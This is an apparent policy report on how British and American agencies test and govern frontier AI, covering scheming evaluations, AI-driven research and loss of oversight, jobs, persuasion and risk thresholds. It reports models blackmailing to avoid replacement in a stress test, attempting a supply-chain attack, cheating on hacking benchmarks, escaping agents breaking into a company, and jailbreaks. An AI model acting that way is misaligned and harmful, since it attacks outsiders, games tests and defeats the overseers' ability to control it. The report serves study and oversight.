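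Researchers disagree about how much such simulations prove. Critics of an earlier experiment, in which models resorted to blackmail in an imaginary company, objected that its designers had closed off every other way for the model to reach its goal. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, Lynch, one of the researchers, acknowledged that they had kept removing options until the harmful one was the best available. But he pointed out that the model could always have accepted being replaced. His colleague Evan Hubinger emphasized that the experiment was a stress test and did not represent normal use.

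That objection is weaker against supply-chain simulations than it would have been a year earlier, because a model has now attempted a supply-chain attack on a real project. A simulation still cannot show how often models attempt such attacks in ordinary use. It is better for comparing models under the same conditions, which is how AISI used it.

### The letter of 29 November

Everything so far concerns one agent doing one task. AISI's letter to the prime minister is about what happens when such agents help build their successors. AISI's *Technical primer*, published with the letter, calls delegating this work to agents "AI R&D automation" and uses "recursive self-improvement" only for when the process needs no human intervention. People still set research priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

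De Zoete and Burnikell drew on three years of AISI's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. According to the business site Inc. Russia, Claude models did most of the work, under human supervision, in less than 1 per cent of Anthropic's research tasks in February 2026 and in 26 per cent by August. By then, AI played a substantial part in more than 90 per cent of the company's research work. Anthropic had recorded no fully autonomous process for developing a new model.

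At OpenAI, the average researcher directed agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the agents' work in September would have cost about twice the researchers' pay, excluding shares. These figures don't show how much of the work was useful, because a day spent on a failed experiment counts as much as one that produces a discovery.

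The argument starts from a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and that research produces more capable AI. Years of progress might then take much less time, and the directors thought a substantial acceleration was possible as early as 2027. Trouble can start before research is fully automated. Once agents write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and an error those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of AI.

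The directors wrote that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times. They also knew of no method that fully ensures a model acts as its developers intend, according to HeadTopics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*. Companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, so outsiders learn late what those models can do. The directors were "highly uncertain" but concluded that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them.

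Most of this describes passive loss of control. The argument holds if a company can no longer check what its agents produce, even if no model resists its operators.

The directors did not know when progress would speed up or by how much. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow it, as could AI's difficulty interpreting ambiguous results. The directors also acknowledged that many of their statistics came from the developers' internal estimates. The developers might overstate automation to impress investors or understate it to avoid regulation, and AISI cannot compel them to show their records.

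The one partial check comes from METR, which Anthropic gave access to internal data. METR found that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at "around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. It attributed most of the speedup to using AI in research, though with substantial uncertainty. If progress had gone from 10 units a year to 20, AI would account for between 5 and 10 of the 10 extra units. That is a large effect, but well short of AI building its successors by itself.

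Outsiders cannot fully check METR's work either. The chair of the Commons business committee asked Anthropic about redactions in METR's report. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the missing information because it could help competitors. She accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify.

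### Why progress could be slower

Well before the letter, experts disagreed about how far companies could automate AI research. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* (2026) describes their disagreement at a July 2025 workshop, the assumptions behind it, and the evidence that might resolve it.

Anthropic's figures for research tasks are, on their own, compatible with only a modest gain in speed. Suppose a project consists of 100 tasks that each take a day and must be done in sequence. If AI did 26 of them instantly, the project would take 74 days, and research would go about a third faster. If AI did 90 instantly, it would go ten times as fast. A laboratory could therefore automate much of its work and notice little change, then speed up sharply as AI took over the last few human tasks. Those tasks could also be the hardest to automate, because they include choosing what to study and interpreting ambiguous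 results.

Slower progress would give governments longer to prepare, but it would not fix the weaknesses in safety techniques. The incident in July involved a model that could not have built its own successor.

### What Washington assesses

CAISI has treated rule-breaking mainly as a threat to the accuracy of its tests. In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman described for the centre a search of its past records for runs in which a model solved a task by cheating. The search found cheating rates of at least 4.8 per cent on an internal hacking benchmark, 0.3 per cent on Cybench, and 0.1 to 0.2 per cent for each type of cheating on a programming benchmark.

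These rates are lower than AISI's partly because CAISI counted only solutions that a model reached by cheating, while AISI counted every attempt to cheat that it detected. A failed attack on the wrong machine would appear in the British figures but not in the American ones. CAISI advises other testers to close loopholes, state the rules clearly and review the records. That should make scores more accurate, but a hospital still won't be able to tell from them whether an agent will stay within its instructions on a live network.

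No public American mandate has required anything further since Trump rescinded the 2024 memorandum. CAISI could still examine propensity under its voluntary agreements, or other agencies could do so in secret. When it signed its newest agreements in May, Cybersecurity Dive noted that the standards CAISI would use were unclear.

Much of the assessment therefore falls to the companies. OpenAI investigated Astra and concluded that the model had reached the "Critical" threshold for hacking, which OpenAI had written itself. The company decided that its safeguards had to cover unauthorised action by the model as well as misuse by people. Six companies have agreed under a voluntary White House accord to hire auditors, who may add an outside view.

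The same is true of AI research done by AI, although Senator Banks asked in May how the government would assess it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee the agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic plans to let evaluators from several outside organisations work inside the company, with access comparable to that of its own risk teams.

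If every developer published the same three measures, officials could at least compare the results. The US government is better placed than the UK government to require this, because Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies. Executive Order 14110 once imposed a similar requirement on developers to report their safety tests.

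## Measuring harm to work, opinion and daily life

Officials can measure how often a model cheats at hacking puzzles by running it a few hundred times, but they can't measure how many people it has put out of work this way. If a model can answer nine in ten calls to a bank, its effect on jobs still depends on whether banks buy it and what they then do with their staff. If a bank stops replacing people who leave, the job losses build up over years without anyone being sacked. The call centre might also have shrunk anyway, because customers were already moving to the bank's app. To measure the harm, officials have to follow people and firms over time and estimate what would have happened without AI.

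### How officials measure exposure to AI

Labour statisticians usually start with exposure, which is how far AI could do or assist with the work in an occupation. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* (January 2026) uses an index that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) also uses. To build the index, economists list the human abilities each occupation needs, score how closely AI applications correspond to each ability, and weight the scores by the ability's importance and complexity in that occupation.

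In a simplified example with only two abilities, AI scores 0.9 on written comprehension and 0.1 on manual dexterity. A job that is 80 per cent reading and 20 per cent handwork has an exposure of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. With the proportions reversed, the exposure is 0.26.

The IMF then estimates "complementarity", or how likely AI is to help an exposed worker instead of replacing them. This depends partly on how much personal responsibility the job carries and how serious mistakes would be. Judges and legal clerks both spend much of their time reading, but AI is less likely to replace judges because few societies would let a machine sentence people unsupervised.

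| Share of workers | Exposed, AI more likely to help | Exposed, AI more likely to replace | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 35% | 32% | 33% |
| US | 30% | 30% | 41% |
| Advanced economies, average | 26% | 32% | 42% |

The table does not measure or predict job losses among the 32 per cent of British workers in the middle column. The assessment warns that nobody has extensively checked such indices against what later happened to workers. It also stresses that a job can be exposed to AI without AI being used in it. Only about one in five British firms used AI or planned to, and within the firms that had adopted it, fewer than a third of employees used it. If all firms were the same size, fewer than 7 per cent of workers would be using AI, about a tenth of the share who are exposed. The true figure is probably higher because large firms adopt AI more often.

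The US government published its own measure in August 2026. According to TechInformed, the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five sources to produce it. Three compare AI's abilities with the tasks or abilities each occupation involves, and two use records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The bureau sorted occupations into four categories, placing 206 occupations in the "very high" category.

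The categories only rank occupations against each other, so hardly any occupation would change category if AI became twice as good at every task. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) also explains that the three theoretical sources assume AI abilities no later than mid-2023, and that most of the five sources leave out images and video. All five treat a job as a bundle of separate tasks, but if a model does nine of a job's ten tasks and the tenth needs a person, the employer still has to pay someone.

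Customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but the bureau projects that by 2035 employment will fall by 5 per cent for customer service representatives and grow by nearly 4 per cent for web developers. Web development could grow despite its exposure because a tool that writes much of a website's code could make websites cheap enough for customers to order more.

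Those projections may understate job losses. The Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes that technology will progress as it has in the past, and describes the results as what would follow from its assumptions, not as a forecast. It projects a loss of 141,800 customer service jobs from 2025 to 2035. In the year to May 2025, before that period, the occupation lost 130,180 jobs, as Boesler reported in *US starting to witness heavy job losses in occupations exposed to AI*. At that pace, it would lose the decade's projected total in about 13 months, though that year may have been unusually bad.

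### What has happened to hiring

Boesler's figures cover 18 occupations that the bureau identified in 2024 as likely to be affected by AI. Their combined employment fell by 0.2 per cent in the year to May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 per cent. But one of the 18, medical secretaries and assistants, is growing quickly with the healthcare boom, which hid most of the decline in the rest. Employment in the other 17 fell by 1.6 per cent.

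The best evidence that AI is responsible for job losses comes from payroll records. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used monthly data from ADP, the largest American payroll software company, and found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16 per cent relative to other workers, while employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI does the work itself instead of assisting a person.

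Interest rates are the main alternative explanation. The British assessment cites the Yale Budget Lab, which points out that rates began to rise in early 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and that the industries most sensitive to borrowing costs overlap with those most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly answer this by controlling for shocks that hit a whole firm, since higher rates should affect older staff too. But firms short of money often cut junior hiring first, so interest rates could explain some of the 16 per cent.

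British evidence is more mixed. One study in the assessment found that occupations one standard deviation more exposed to AI had 3.9 per cent fewer job adverts, starting about seven months after ChatGPT's release. Adverts returned to their original level after around 20 months, which is evidence against a permanent loss of work. Danish researchers with detailed records on individual workers found no measurable effect on earnings or hours, even among people who used AI intensively every day.

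The estimated size of any national effect depends heavily on the baseline used. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report by the Burning Glass Institute and the group RAISE US, which found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs in America than if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. The report's researchers caution that interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may account for part of the gap. If growth after 2019 would have been half a percentage point a year slower even without AI, the expected total would be about 1.1 million lower, and only 400,000 jobs would be missing.

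AI has probably reduced hiring of young Americans in the most exposed occupations. The payroll study supports this because it compares workers within the same firm, and its finding remains when technology companies are excluded. The evidence for a large effect on total employment is much weaker. Most of the studies cover 2025 or earlier, when AI agents could do far less than they can now.

In Britain, even the number of people with jobs is uncertain. Sharma's *AI is boosting UK productivity, but it's coming at a cost* reports that between the third quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2026, employment fell by 133,000 according to tax records but rose by 377,000 according to the official statistics. The gap of 510,000 is larger than many plausible effects of AI over that period. Economists at the London School of Economics used the tax records and found that productivity had grown by 1.6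 per cent a year. They thought AI was probably an early cause. Much of that growth would disappear if they used the official job count.

### Building better job statistics

The January assessment came with a new AI and the Future of Work Unit. The unit, with a panel from business and trade unions, was to monitor AI's effects and advise when new policies were needed, as Markson (2026) reported in *New cross-government AI and Future of Work Unit launched*. It planned six groups of indicators, including the length of task that AI agents can complete and new kinds of job. The AI Security Institute (AISI) contributed a pilot study of how much AI speeds up common work tasks, described in its *AI and the future of work*.

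In June 2026 the unit became part of the AI Economics Institute, which the Treasury and DSIT set up under Simon Johnson, a Nobel Prize-winning economist. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Economics Institute* (2026) says more than 20 large companies have agreed to share data on how they use AI, and that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Microsoft have promised to collaborate. The institute does not set policy. Ministers broke up DSIT six weeks after the institute's launch.

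Johnson wants to link the companies' data to tax records and the business register, according to Head Topics' *UK AI Economics Institute Links Corporate Data with Tax Records*. This would address the main weakness in the existing evidence. Researchers could match firms that adopted AI with similar firms that did not, and follow pay and employment in both. The AI companies' published usage figures generally leave out business accounts, where much of the replacement of workers would happen. But companies provide the data voluntarily, and those planning large job cuts have a good reason not to take part. Early adopters may also be better-managed firms that would have grown faster without AI.

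The Department for Work and Pensions has been slower. PoliticsHome reported that Diana Johnson, then employment minister, told an MP the department had made "no current assessment" of AI's potential impact on employment, though the government was planning for several outcomes. Another MP asked in November how the department was monitoring entry-level jobs. The answer, in UK Parliament's *Labour Market* (2026), cited the AI Economics Institute and its extra £23 million but gave no figures for entry-level jobs.

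The AI Action Plan of July 2025 told the Department of Labor to create an AI Workforce Research Hub. In April 2026, an official said the department hoped to unveil it in "the coming months" with data that private companies had never shared before, according to FedScoop's *Labor Department nears launch of AI workforce hub*. The department's *AI workforce hub* page describes the hub in the future tense. The delay matters because a statistical series needs a few years of data from before a change to show the change clearly, and GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts* notes that some developers and economists expect large effects within one to five years.

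### Persuasion

Persuasion is easier to study because researchers can randomly choose who talks to a chatbot. AISI and several universities did this in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*). In the study, 76,977 British adults talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after. The model argued for a position the researchers had chosen, and a control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect is the difference between the two groups' average ratings afterwards.

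Conversations lasted nine minutes on average. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by about 9 points, compared with 6.1 points for a 200-word message that the same model wrote. The researchers then studied what made models more persuasive.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | 3.5 |
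| A second model picks the most persuasive reply (open models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

Tailoring arguments to each individual, which many people had feared, did little to make AI more persuasive. Packing the conversation with factual claims worked much better. The method in the third row also matters for security, because it made a small open model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. A government that watched only frontier models would miss such a model.

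Overall, 81 per cent of the models' claims were accurate, but the newer GPT-4o was less accurate when the researchers told it to use facts (62 per cent) than when they gave it other instructions (78 per cent). The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to make things up did not make it more convincing. They look more like a side effect of producing so many claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues combined the most persuasive settings, they estimated that opinions shifted by 15.9 points, or 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start, and 30 per cent of the claims were inaccurate. Each of these conversations contained about 22 claims, far more than most people would check.

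A shift in survey ratings may not change an election result. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants retained 36 to 42 per cent of the original shift. They were paid to take part, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* notes that the real effect may depend on whether people will sustain demanding political conversations with a machine. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes this study and a second paper, which together covered four countries. In many cases the chatbots moved opposition voters' preferences by 10 points or more. Voter preferences are closer to votes than survey ratings are, but participants were still only stating them to researchers.

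As a rough illustration, suppose 1,000 of a constituency's 50,000 voters have a long conversation with a persuasive chatbot, and a month later 20 of them switch from one leading party to the other. The margin would move by 40 votes, which would change very few results, although Labour won Hendon by 15 votes in 2024. If rival parties used chatbots too, some of the effect would cancel out.

To replace those invented numbers with real ones, officials would need to know how many undecided voters discuss politics with chatbots and which way the chatbots shift their views. AI companies hold that data. AISI's experiments give a good estimate of how much a conversation can change people's views, but they used models from May 2025 or earlier, and the researchers expected models to keep getting more persuasive.

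### Emotional reliance

AISI's Trends Report of December 2025 included a representative survey of 2,028 people in Britain. A third had used AI for emotional support, companionship or social contact in the past year, including 8 per cent who did so every week and 4 per cent who did so every day. Most of these users turned to general assistants such as ChatGPT rather than products sold as companions, so a regulator that looked only at companion apps would miss most of this use.

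The survey measured use, which may be harmless or helpful. Loneliness might lead people to use chatbots, or talking to chatbots instead of friends might make people lonelier, and a single survey cannot tell which is happening. A trial could, by randomly giving some participants a companion chatbot and following everyone for months.

As a partial substitute, AISI used posts from a large online forum for users of AI companions. When the companion service went down, posts describing anxiety, low mood and restlessness rose sharply. Outages happen for technical reasons unrelated to how users feel, so this is decent evidence that losing access distressed some people. But the people who post on such a forum are probably among the most attached users.

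The survey is least informative about the people most at risk. About 81 of the 2,028 respondents, or 4 per cent, were daily users. If one in 20 of them were suicidal, the sample would include about four such people, too few to learn anything about how a chatbot affected them. Survey panels like this normally recruit only adults, so children need a separate study.

In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit the harm that companion chatbots do to children and teenagers. The FTC can compel answers, which AISI cannot. But it can only collect what the companies have measured, so a company that never checked whether its young users were becoming dependent would have little to report.

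### Discrimination and fraud

Some official bodies still measure bias in particular uses of AI. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the facial recognition software that police use to search their image database. Results published in December 2025 showed that, at one setting, the software produced false matches for 0.04 per cent of white people, 4.0 per cent of Asian people and 5.5 per cent of Black people. This laboratory test comes close to measuring the harm because police run the software in much the same way, although the number of innocent people officers stop also depends on what they do with a match.

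Recruitment is harder to test from outside. In November 2024, Britain's data-protection regulator reported on its audits of companies that supply AI hiring tools. It found that some tools let employers filter out applicants with certain protected characteristics, while others guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity, often from their names. The regulator made almost 300 recommendations, but its audits did not show how many people had lost an interview because of these practices.

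NIST also tests facial recognition software for differences between demographic groups. In 2024 it started a broader programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which was meant to test models, attack them deliberately and study what happens when ordinary people use them. The pilot used harmless stand-ins for real risks, such as a chatbot that had to discuss television programmes without giving away the plot. This was a sensible way to try out the method, but NIST does not appear to have followed it with regular measurements of real services.

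American enforcement has also moved away from statistics. In April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to "disparate impact" cases, which rest on unequal results and do not require proof of intent. This affects AI more than most fields, because software has no motives and unequal results are often the only evidence of discrimination.

Fraud statistics are much better, but they reveal little about AI's role. Americans told the FTC that they had lost $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, a quarter more than the year before, although the number of reports barely changed. More convincing AI-written messages could explain that pattern, but so could a shift towards investment scams. In England and Wales, the national crime survey also interviews victims who never went to the police, which makes it better for following trends, but victims seldom know whether software cloned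 a caller's voice.

### Regulators, courts and the missing trend

The two countries divide these harms among many bodies.

| Harm | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | AI Economics Institute | Bureau of Labor Statistics; Department of Labor's planned hub |
| Persuasion | AISI for experiments; culture department for disinformation policy | CAISI, for foreign influence only |
| Emotional reliance | AISI for its survey; Ofcom for online services | FTC |
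| Discrimination | Equality and data-protection regulators | Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; NIST for facial recognition |
| Fraud | National statistics office; Financial Conduct Authority | FTC; FBI |

Responsibility for measuring AI's effect on jobs is clearer in Britain than in the United States, and Britain has also done more work on persuasion and emotional reliance. AISI's work on those two subjects is vulnerable, though, because the remit ministers gave it in 2025 mentions neither. The United States has stronger legal powers to get information from companies, but it has not assigned anyone to measure how American chatbots affect American voters.

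British policy largely assumes, with good reason, that existing regulators and courts should handle such harms. Tribunals deal with actual people and losses, so they don't have to guess what AI might do. Regulators know their industries and can fine companies, and courts can force companies to open their records. In 2025 a federal judge in California allowed older job applicants to bring a collective claim against Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers. Evidence from a case like that could reveal more than any voluntary survey.

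But people bring cases only when they know they have been harmed. Applicants rejected by software usually get the same short email as other rejected applicants. A regulator can't tell from ten complaints whether a hiring tool treats one applicant in 50 unfairly or one in 50,000, or whether this year's version is worse than last year's. Courts are slow too, and by the time a judge rules on a tool, its maker may have replaced the underlying model several times.

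Governments already know how to fill this gap for discrimination. In a study published in 2009, the Department for Work and Pensions had researchers send employers matched job applications that differed mainly in the applicant's name. Applicants with white-sounding names needed nine applications to get a positive response, while those with names suggesting an ethnic minority needed 16. Researchers could repeat the exercise every year with employers that screen applications using AI and with employers that don't. They would need to send many applications, because with 1,000 pairs and response rates of 12 and 9 per cent, the three-point difference would only just exceed the margin of error of about 2.7 points.

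## Publishing the findings and acting on them

The Department for Work and Pensions published its study of job applications, which let employers dispute the method and gave ministers a figure to act on. By contrast, CAISI stopped publishing its assessments of AI models in June 2026. AISI still publishes, but neither government has said what test result would be bad enough to keep a model off the market.

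### What the two institutes publish

AISI usually publishes a model's score, the number of attempts and any conditions that made the test easier. It has also admitted mistakes, such as the router error in Zero Energy, but it keeps the details of its most dangerous tasks secret. AI companies publish some of AISI's findings in their own reports. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* points out that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable each list several weaknesses that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may still have found some, since each company chooses what its report includes.

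CAISI's best-known public reports were on DeepSeek's models. Days after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told the centre to stop publishing such assessments while agencies put the order into effect, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The centre kept testing models internally. The White House had earlier made it take down an announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that CAISI has no permanent legal standing, which helps to explain why officials could stop it from publishing with just an instruction.

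Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in a letter dated 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that CAISI's work on DeepSeek let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked the administration to allow publication "to the extent possible". He welcomed the NSA's part in testing and wanted it to work with CAISI.

In early August a White House official said the agencies had finished the order's testing framework, which weakened the original reason for the halt. But ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre was still not publishing its research. AISI did publish the two institutes' joint test of Kimi K3 in July, and NIST continues to issue draft guidance. The framework also remains unpublished, and the White House cyber office has refused to release key documents about it despite a September agreement with a group that had sued for them, according to The Information's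 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### What secrecy protects

A report that describes how a model broke into a network could serve as instructions for a criminal. Criminals can use even a score alone to choose which model to try first. But a score helps them much less than a method does, and once a model is on sale they can test it themselves.

Defenders gain more than attackers do from a published score. If a hospital learns that models can now exploit a certain kind of flaw, it has a reason to fix that flaw this month instead of next year. Publication also lets outsiders correct the testers. Because CAISI and AISI both described their benchmarks, a reader can see why the two agencies disagreed about how far DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind the frontier. A minister who received either estimate in a secret briefing, without the method, might have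 planned for the wrong delay.

How long a finding should stay secret depends on whether anyone can fix the weakness. A software company can repair a flaw, so testers can publish the details once customers have installed the repair. A working method for making a pathogen may have to stay secret indefinitely, because nobody can repair the human immune system in the same way. In both cases, a government can publish the score, the number of attempts and the uncertainty, and let outside specialists with security clearance examine the rest.

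Secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. ABC News reported that critics of CAISI's closer ties to the White House fear officials could alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention. If CAISI published its results, readers could at least compare them with AISI's.

### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

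In June 2026, the US government acted on a finding it did not publish. Anthropic had just released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a limited group.

| Date | What happened | What the public did not learn |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic released both models | – |
| Before 12 June | CAISI apparently tested the model | The results |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, and Anthropic switched off both models for everyone | The evidence for the order |
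| 26 June | Mythos 5 returned for a set of trusted partners | How officials chose the partners |
| 30 June | The department lifted the remaining controls | What had changed since 12 June |

The order reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on a Friday, according to Mint's *Anthropic 'abruptly' disables Fable 5, Mythos 5*. It covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide within hours. In National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), lawyers called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

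Chow (2026) wrote in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had reportedly found ways past the model's safeguards. Anthropic understood the concern to be a jailbreak that might let users get help with some hacking tasks, such as finding software flaws. It called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence. According to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*, the company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law.

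Outsiders could see that the order was broad, but could not judge whether the danger justified it. A jailbreak alone does not distinguish Fable 5 from its competitors, because by the end of 2025 AISI had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. Officials needed to know how long this jailbreak took to find, what it let a user do, and whether an older model could already do the same. They may have known all of this. Anthropic had a commercial reason to play the problem down, so its account doesn't settle whether the order was justified.

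The choice of export controls is harder to defend. A ban on foreign users would not stop an American criminal from using the same jailbreak. The ban removed the danger only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign and so blocked everyone, including companies that were using the models to find flaws in their own software.

CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the decision. Its director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department still gave no public explanation when it withdrew the controls.

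On 3 August five senators sent the administration nine questions in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). They asked what standards and legal powers officials had used, how a company could appeal, and how officials would tell an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable danger. They also asked about any changes to a model that officials had demanded under threat of a penalty. OpenAI had limited access to GPT-5.6 on 26 June after talks with the administration, apparently without being ordered to, so there may have been no formal decision to appeal.

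The senators warned that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models, and noted that one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled after the June order. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence. The letter's stronger example is the company that OpenAI's escaped agents broke into that summer. The company had to use a Chinese model to investigate the attack because American models refused to help with much of the work.

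### Who decides how much risk is too much

A risk threshold is a level of risk, set in advance, at which someone has to act. Some policies use several thresholds to divide risk into tiers, each with its own precautions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that clear tiers help developers, regulators and the public discuss what level of risk is acceptable.

Testers measure abilities, so a government has to convert its risk threshold into a test result. Suppose ministers will accept an expected loss of £10 million a year from one kind of AI-assisted attack. Intelligence agencies expect 20 groups to attempt it each year, and each success would cost £50 million. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected loss is 20 × p × £50 million, which stays within the limit only if p is 1 per cent or less. If a developer released the model's weights and the number of groups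 rose to 100, the highest acceptable p would fall to 0.2 per cent.

AISI could help estimate p, and the intelligence agencies could estimate the number of attackers. Neither has special authority to decide that £10 million is acceptable. That is a political choice, which the companies now largely make themselves.

METR proposed in 2023 that developers write safety policies explaining how they would keep risk acceptable, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted twelve such policies. The UK government encouraged the practice before the Bletchley summit, and its *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) included advice on setting thresholds in advance. A written policy is better than none because outsiders can hold the company to it. But the company can change the policy, and it also decides whether its model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI, for example,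 wrote the "Critical" threshold for hacking and later judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached it.

The NSA's secret benchmark contains a government threshold for which models enter a voluntary testing scheme, but that threshold does not oblige anyone to stop a release.

Precise thresholds can give a false impression of certainty, because they rest on guesses about the number of attackers and the cost of an attack. Ministers could instead publish ranges and revise them as evidence arrives. If the United States had published even a rough threshold before June, Anthropic and Congress could have asked whether Fable 5 crossed it.

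### The ten gaps in British law

On 18 November 2026, MPs on the cross-party Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the most detailed official criticism so far of Britain's arrangements. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees had described their safety concerns at a hearing, and the companies and AISI had then given evidence. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee concluded that frontier AI was advancing faster than people's ability to manage its risks.

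The MPs want an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a new regulator separate from AISI, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology law. Governments normally take two months to answer such reports, so the last column draws on ministers' other statements up to early December.

| What is missing | What the committee proposes | The government's position |
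|---|---|---|
| 1. Definitions of unacceptable harm, and risk thresholds | Ministers set the limits, using AISI's evidence | Humans must stay in control of AI; no thresholds published |
| 2. Legal powers to get access to models | Developers of high-risk systems must give independent evaluators meaningful access | Access stays voluntary; the business secretary fears a law would drive models away |
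| 3. Independent checks on safety claims | The regulator can require them | Supports outside checks in principle, without a legal duty |
| 4. Controls on training, testing and internal use | The regulator can pause high-risk training and testing | Asks companies to be transparent; no power to pause |
| 5. Safety evidence before release | Compulsory assessments under independent scrutiny, repeated after material changes | Wants most AI regulated at the point of use |
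| 6. Compulsory incident reports | Developers report incidents and near misses | Plans compulsory reports of serious cyberattacks; still studying near misses |
| 7. Power to stop a model | The regulator can delay or ban a release, or suspend a service | Not in the November plans |
| 8. Safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | Stronger safeguards, and international cooperation on high-risk releases | Wants AI kept from "bad actors"; no specific rule for open-weight models |
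| 9. Liability and redress | Clear responsibility along the supply chain, and routes to compensation | Not in the November plans |
| 10. Protection for whistleblowers | Protected channels for raising concerns | Not in the November plans |

Narayan gave the government's position on the fifth gap in April, when he was asked about independent safety assessments before companies develop systems with dangerous offensive capabilities. He replied that the government believed the "vast majority" of AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, and that AISI's role was to build evidence. Regulation at the point of use suits a recruitment tool, whose harm depends on how an employer uses it, but is much less suited to a model that attacks outsiders during the developer's own tests, because that harm happens before any customer uses the model.

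The first gap affects most of the others because the committee's new duties would apply to "high-risk" systems. Until ministers define that term, developers can't know whether they have to give access or submit an assessment. The whistleblower proposal also matters more than its place in the list suggests, because staff may be the only people who know about a dangerous model that their company uses internally. Former employees described contracts and financial penalties that discourage staff from speaking out.

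A British regulator would have limited reach because, as the committee acknowledges, American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models outside British jurisdiction. The regulator could suspend a service in Britain, but it could not easily stop a training run in California or recall weights that people had already downloaded. Its influence would depend mainly on companies wanting to sell to British customers, which is also why ministers worry about companies leaving.

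### Reporting incidents and near misses

Incident reports can reveal dangers that tests miss. The Future Society (2026), which brought experts together to discuss serious AI incidents, argues that such reports provide the evidence needed to set and adjust thresholds.

Near misses are especially useful because they are more common than serious incidents. Suppose a country normally has three serious AI incidents a year and then has six. If the incidents are independent, chance alone would produce six or more in about one year out of 12, so officials could not be sure that anything had changed. If near misses rose from 300 to 600, officials could rule out chance. They would still need to know how many agents companies were running, since twice as many agents might explain the whole rise.

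They would also need to know how hard each company had looked for near misses. A company that monitors every agent will report more of them than one that monitors none, even if its agents behave better. Punishing high counts would therefore encourage companies to stop looking, so a regulator would do better to penalise failures to report.

According to 10 Downing Street, Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require serious attacks on essential services to be reported within 24 hours and impose tougher fines on those who cut corners. The bill does not cover central government. After the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, ministers promised only an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should cover government services.

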